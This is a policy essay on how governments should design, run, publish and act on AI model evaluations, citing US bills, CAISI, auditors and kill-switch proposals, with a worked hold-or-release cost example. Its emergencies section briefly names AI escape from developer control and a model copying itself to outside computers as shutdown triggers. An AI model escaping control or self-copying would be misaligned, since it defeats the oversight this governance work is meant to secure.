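A policy office knows which decisions are coming up, so it should help choose the evaluation questions. The technical body should write the tasks and decide how to score them, because those choices need expertise and a political adviser could use them to make a result look better.

In the United States, the main alternative to having the government design evaluations is a market of private designers. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting the Obernolte–Trahan draft, makes the case well, arguing that adequate tests do not exist yet, that nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe, and that the science will need to be rebuilt repeatedly. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues in a press release carried by Capitol Releases that competing verifiers can keep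 up with AI where fixed rules can't.

Competition among verifiers would probably produce more kinds of test, but a developer who can choose its verifier may choose the one with the easiest test. A government institute could prevent this by maintaining a common set of tests that every model must take, keeping some of the tasks secret, and letting verifiers compete on the tests they add. The draft Great American AI Act has a weaker protection, which would let CAISI revoke the licence of an auditor whose methods are obsolete.

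### Running tests

The dispute over who should run the tests is between public and private testers, since hardly anyone thinks policy advisers should do it. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that private organisations are "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading developers, so the government could test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry. AISI's record supports this view, since its testers work for the government and have found many flaws that the developers then fixed.

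Outside auditors would be more independent of a developer than the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX were of Boeing, but not much more if the developer can hire and replace them. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator paid this way could still have a reason to favor the developer, because it may want to be hired again.

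The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, possibly through a levy on developers, so that safety claims no longer depend on vendors the companies choose. The Great American AI Act draft would also have protected auditors from liability for losses caused by a model they had audited. This protection would make it easier for auditors to take on risky clients, but it would remove one reason to be careful and is hard to reconcile with Freedman's promise that verifiers will answer for real-world outcomes.

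Public testing needs money and staff, and the bills differ widely in what they would provide. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, and Roll Call reported that the committee's Republican chairman told members he would support more. The Great American AI Act draft included $100 million a year, plus fees. H.R. 9363 would also let CAISI hire up to 15 experts on special pay, with a cap tied to the vice president's salary. Divided among five developers, that would be three experts each, a small number if Congress also wanted evaluators inside every company. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a rule against releasing untested models is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test them.

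A mixed arrangement may be the most realistic for the next few years. The public institute would run the most dangerous tests itself, such as those for weapons knowledge, and assign the rest to accredited private testers. It would also repeat a random sample of their tests without telling them which ones. Developers will be using private auditors anyway, since Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

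### Interpreting results

Officials near a leader see things that testers do not, including intelligence on who is trying to steal a model and how well hospitals have patched their software. They may understand the overall danger better. But if they also write the technical conclusion, nobody can tell later whether the testers' view was changed before it reached the leader. The technical body should write its own assessment of what the model can do and how sure it is. Intelligence agencies can add a separate paper on who might misuse the model, and the policy office can combine the two.

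H.R. 9363 has a good but little-noticed provision on this. It would give CAISI's director a place in any interagency discussion of AI policy that the President's office convenes. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, though no one would be obliged to read them. Under the bill, the centre could have claimed a place when officials first discussed restricting Anthropic's models in June, although the White House might have answered that a few phone calls were not a formal process.

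A signed and dated document would help more. It should give a range instead of one number, list the tests, and include the opinions of any testers who disagree. An expert committee like India's could question the testers before the document reaches the decision-makers, provided the committee does so within a few days and cannot rewrite the text.

### Publishing

The halt on CAISI's reports is a strong reason not to let a coordinating office control publication. The technical body should publish its reports by default, within a fixed number of days.

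Officials at the centre have one strong argument for withholding material. Two reports that are harmless separately may reveal a method when read together, and only people with access to both, and to secret intelligence, will notice. The office should therefore be able to hold something back, but only for a security reason that a named official states in writing, even one as brief as "describes an unpatched flaw". The institute would publish the rest, the delay would end on a set date unless the official renewed it, and a congressional or parliamentary committee would receive the full text. A yearly count of withheld reports would show whether withholding had become routine.

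H.R. 9363 falls well short of this. The director "may" publish an evaluation but doesn't have to, and a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary probably won't publish one against the Secretary's wishes. The developer would also have to agree before anything it had shared became public, so a company could keep the most embarrassing part out of a report. The bill does subject the centre's publications to the internal review that NIST's laboratories use, as far as the director finds practicable. Scientists normally carry out such reviews, so this gives some protection against editing by political staff, but it doesn't require the director to publish anything.

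### Deciding what follows

Deciding whether to hold back a model involves values as well as facts, so someone who answers to voters should make the decision. The case for giving testers a veto instead rests mainly on the FDA, which could refuse thalidomide because its reviewers had the power to reject drugs. A minister who wants good relations with a developer might not block a model when necessary. But testers with a veto would be making that value judgment on voters' behalf.

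The American bills limit the politician in different ways. Under the Great American AI Act draft, an attorney general would have to persuade a court, which would protect companies from favouritism but could take weeks. Several officials could bring the case, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure", as Trahan's office puts it. The MONITOR Act would require approval for every advanced model. This would turn Washington's present informal practice into a licensing system, but someone would have to sign each approval. The SAFE AI Act would set standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Beyond decisions on single releases, it would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

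Anthropic's draft sets a much higher bar. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its policies sensible. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. The reported wording specifies how large the harm must be but not how probable, and most disputes will be about probability.

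Whoever makes the final decision should give written, signed reasons for any departure from the technical body's recommendation. The leader keeps the final say but has to take responsibility for the decision. Under such a rule, there would have been a record of whether Lutnick followed CAISI's advice on Fable.

### A hypothetical decision to hold or release

A made-up example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose that holding a model for three months has a cost, C, of 1 unit, which covers lost sales and the good the model would have done. Releasing it could cause harm, H, of 50 units, and the probability of that harm is p. Assume for now that a hold prevents the harm completely. Releasing the model then costs pH on average, and holding it costs C for certain, so the government should hold if

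p > C/H = 1/50 = 2 per cent.

The institute supplies p, because p depends on the model and its likely misuse. The policy office supplies C and H, because they depend on how much people value the benefits and fear the harm. The model is released if the institute reports 0.5 per cent and withheld if it reports 10 per cent.

Suppose the institute reports that p is between 1 and 4 per cent. The formula no longer gives an answer, because the threshold falls within that range. The decision then depends on how the government treats uncertainty.

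| Rule for a range | Figure to compare with 2 per cent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use the highest value | 4 per cent | Hold |
| Use the midpoint | 2.5 per cent | Hold |
| Use the geometric mean, the square root of 1 × 4 | 2 per cent | Exactly on the line |
| Use the lowest value | 1 per cent | Release |

Each of these rules has merits. Taking the highest value suits a government that fears disaster more than delay. The geometric mean suits estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. But a minister who chooses the rule after seeing the range is choosing the result, and can still claim to be following the experts. The office therefore has to set the rule publicly, for all models, before anyone sees the range.

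The office also has to fix C and H before it reads the report. If it cut H from 50 to 20 afterwards, the line would move to 5 per cent and the model would pass under every rule in the table. Testers can cheat as well. If the rule uses the highest value, testers who want a hold can report a wide range, such as 1 to 6 per cent. A guideline should define what a range means, for instance that the testers think there is a 90 per cent chance the true figure lies inside it. Reviewers could check over several years whether the ranges were too wide, though serious harms will hopefully be too rare to provide many cases.

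Sometimes the best response to a wide range is another test. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1 or 4 per cent. Releasing the model now would bring an average loss of 1.25 units, and holding it a loss of 1. A test that revealed the true figure would let the government release in the first case, with a loss of 0.5, and hold in the second, with a loss of 1, for an average of 0.75. The test is therefore worth up to 0.25 units, or about three weeks of delay if a three-month delay is a loss of 1 unit. A fixed rule could allow one short extension for such a test.

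The assumption that a hold prevents all the harm is too generous. If open models with similar skills will appear within months, a hold may only give hospitals time to patch their software and prevent half the harm. The threshold for holding the model then doubles to 4 per cent. The institute's whole range is at or below that, so the government should release the model under any of the rules. How much a hold would achieve is mostly a factual question, which the institute and the cyber agencies are better placed to answer than the policy office.

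### Disagreements and missed deadlines

In the example, the office and the institute can disagree about p. The office should be free to attach a second opinion, perhaps from the NSA, but not to replace the institute's figure. A minister who issues a written override would then have to identify the disagreement. The minister might accept the institute's range but think the benefits of release are larger than the office assumed, or might trust the second opinion more. Either reason is legitimate, and voters and legislators could judge it.

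Testers will disagree with one another too. If CAISI reports 1 per cent and a private auditor reports 4, one of them has probably missed something, and averaging the two figures would hide that. They should compare their methods for a few days, and if they still can't explain the gap, the decision-maker should see both figures. The developer should also have a chance to reply before a decision. Anthropic argued in June that weaker models could write the same attack code as Fable, and a tester could have checked that claim quickly.

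Each deadline needs a default outcome, because some reviews will run late. Under the drug law of 1960, a drug was approved if the FDA did not respond in time, so companies gained from every government delay. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, an overworked or hostile office could block a model by doing nothing. A fairer rule would make whoever caused the delay bear the consequences. The clock would stop while a developer withheld access or changed the model. If the institute ran out of time, it would get one short extension and would then have to report its findings so far, with a suitably wide range of uncertainty. If the policy office failed to decide on time, the institute's recommendation would take effect. The FDA's experience with last-minute approvals suggests that any deadline will tempt reviewers to rush, which is another reason to let them report uncertainty instead of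 a simple pass or fail.

### Emergencies

Some dangers require action before a 30-day review could be completed, so in an emergency a political leader should be able to act first and collect the evidence afterwards. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that models can do doubled every five months, it would grow about twelvefold in that time. During those 18 months, the United States might have the power to halt models without the standards or embedded evaluators meant to inform its use.

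In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe the power as "targeted" at serious and immediate danger. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (Bureau of AI, 2026) objects that recent state and federal proposals assume someone will recognise a catastrophe in time. It asks what evidence would trigger a shutdown, who could order it and whether anyone had tested the procedure. These are fair questions. The technical body could list the triggers in advance, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and the policy office could approve the list as it would any other threshold.

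A halt also has to work in practice. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The government could order a shutdown or restrict a model (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Adding regular drills would cost little, and they might reveal, for example, that a hospital depends on the model and needs a backup before anyone switches it off.

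The government must learn of dangers quickly. The draft Great American AI Act would require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and within 15 days otherwise. Anthropic's draft would give evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. An evaluator who found the danger on the first day of a month-long assessment could wait almost five weeks to report it, so the 72 hours should run from the discovery.

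After an emergency order, the institute should have a few days to write its own assessment, whether or not it supports the leader's decision. A court or legislature would then have that assessment when deciding whether to extend the order beyond two weeks.
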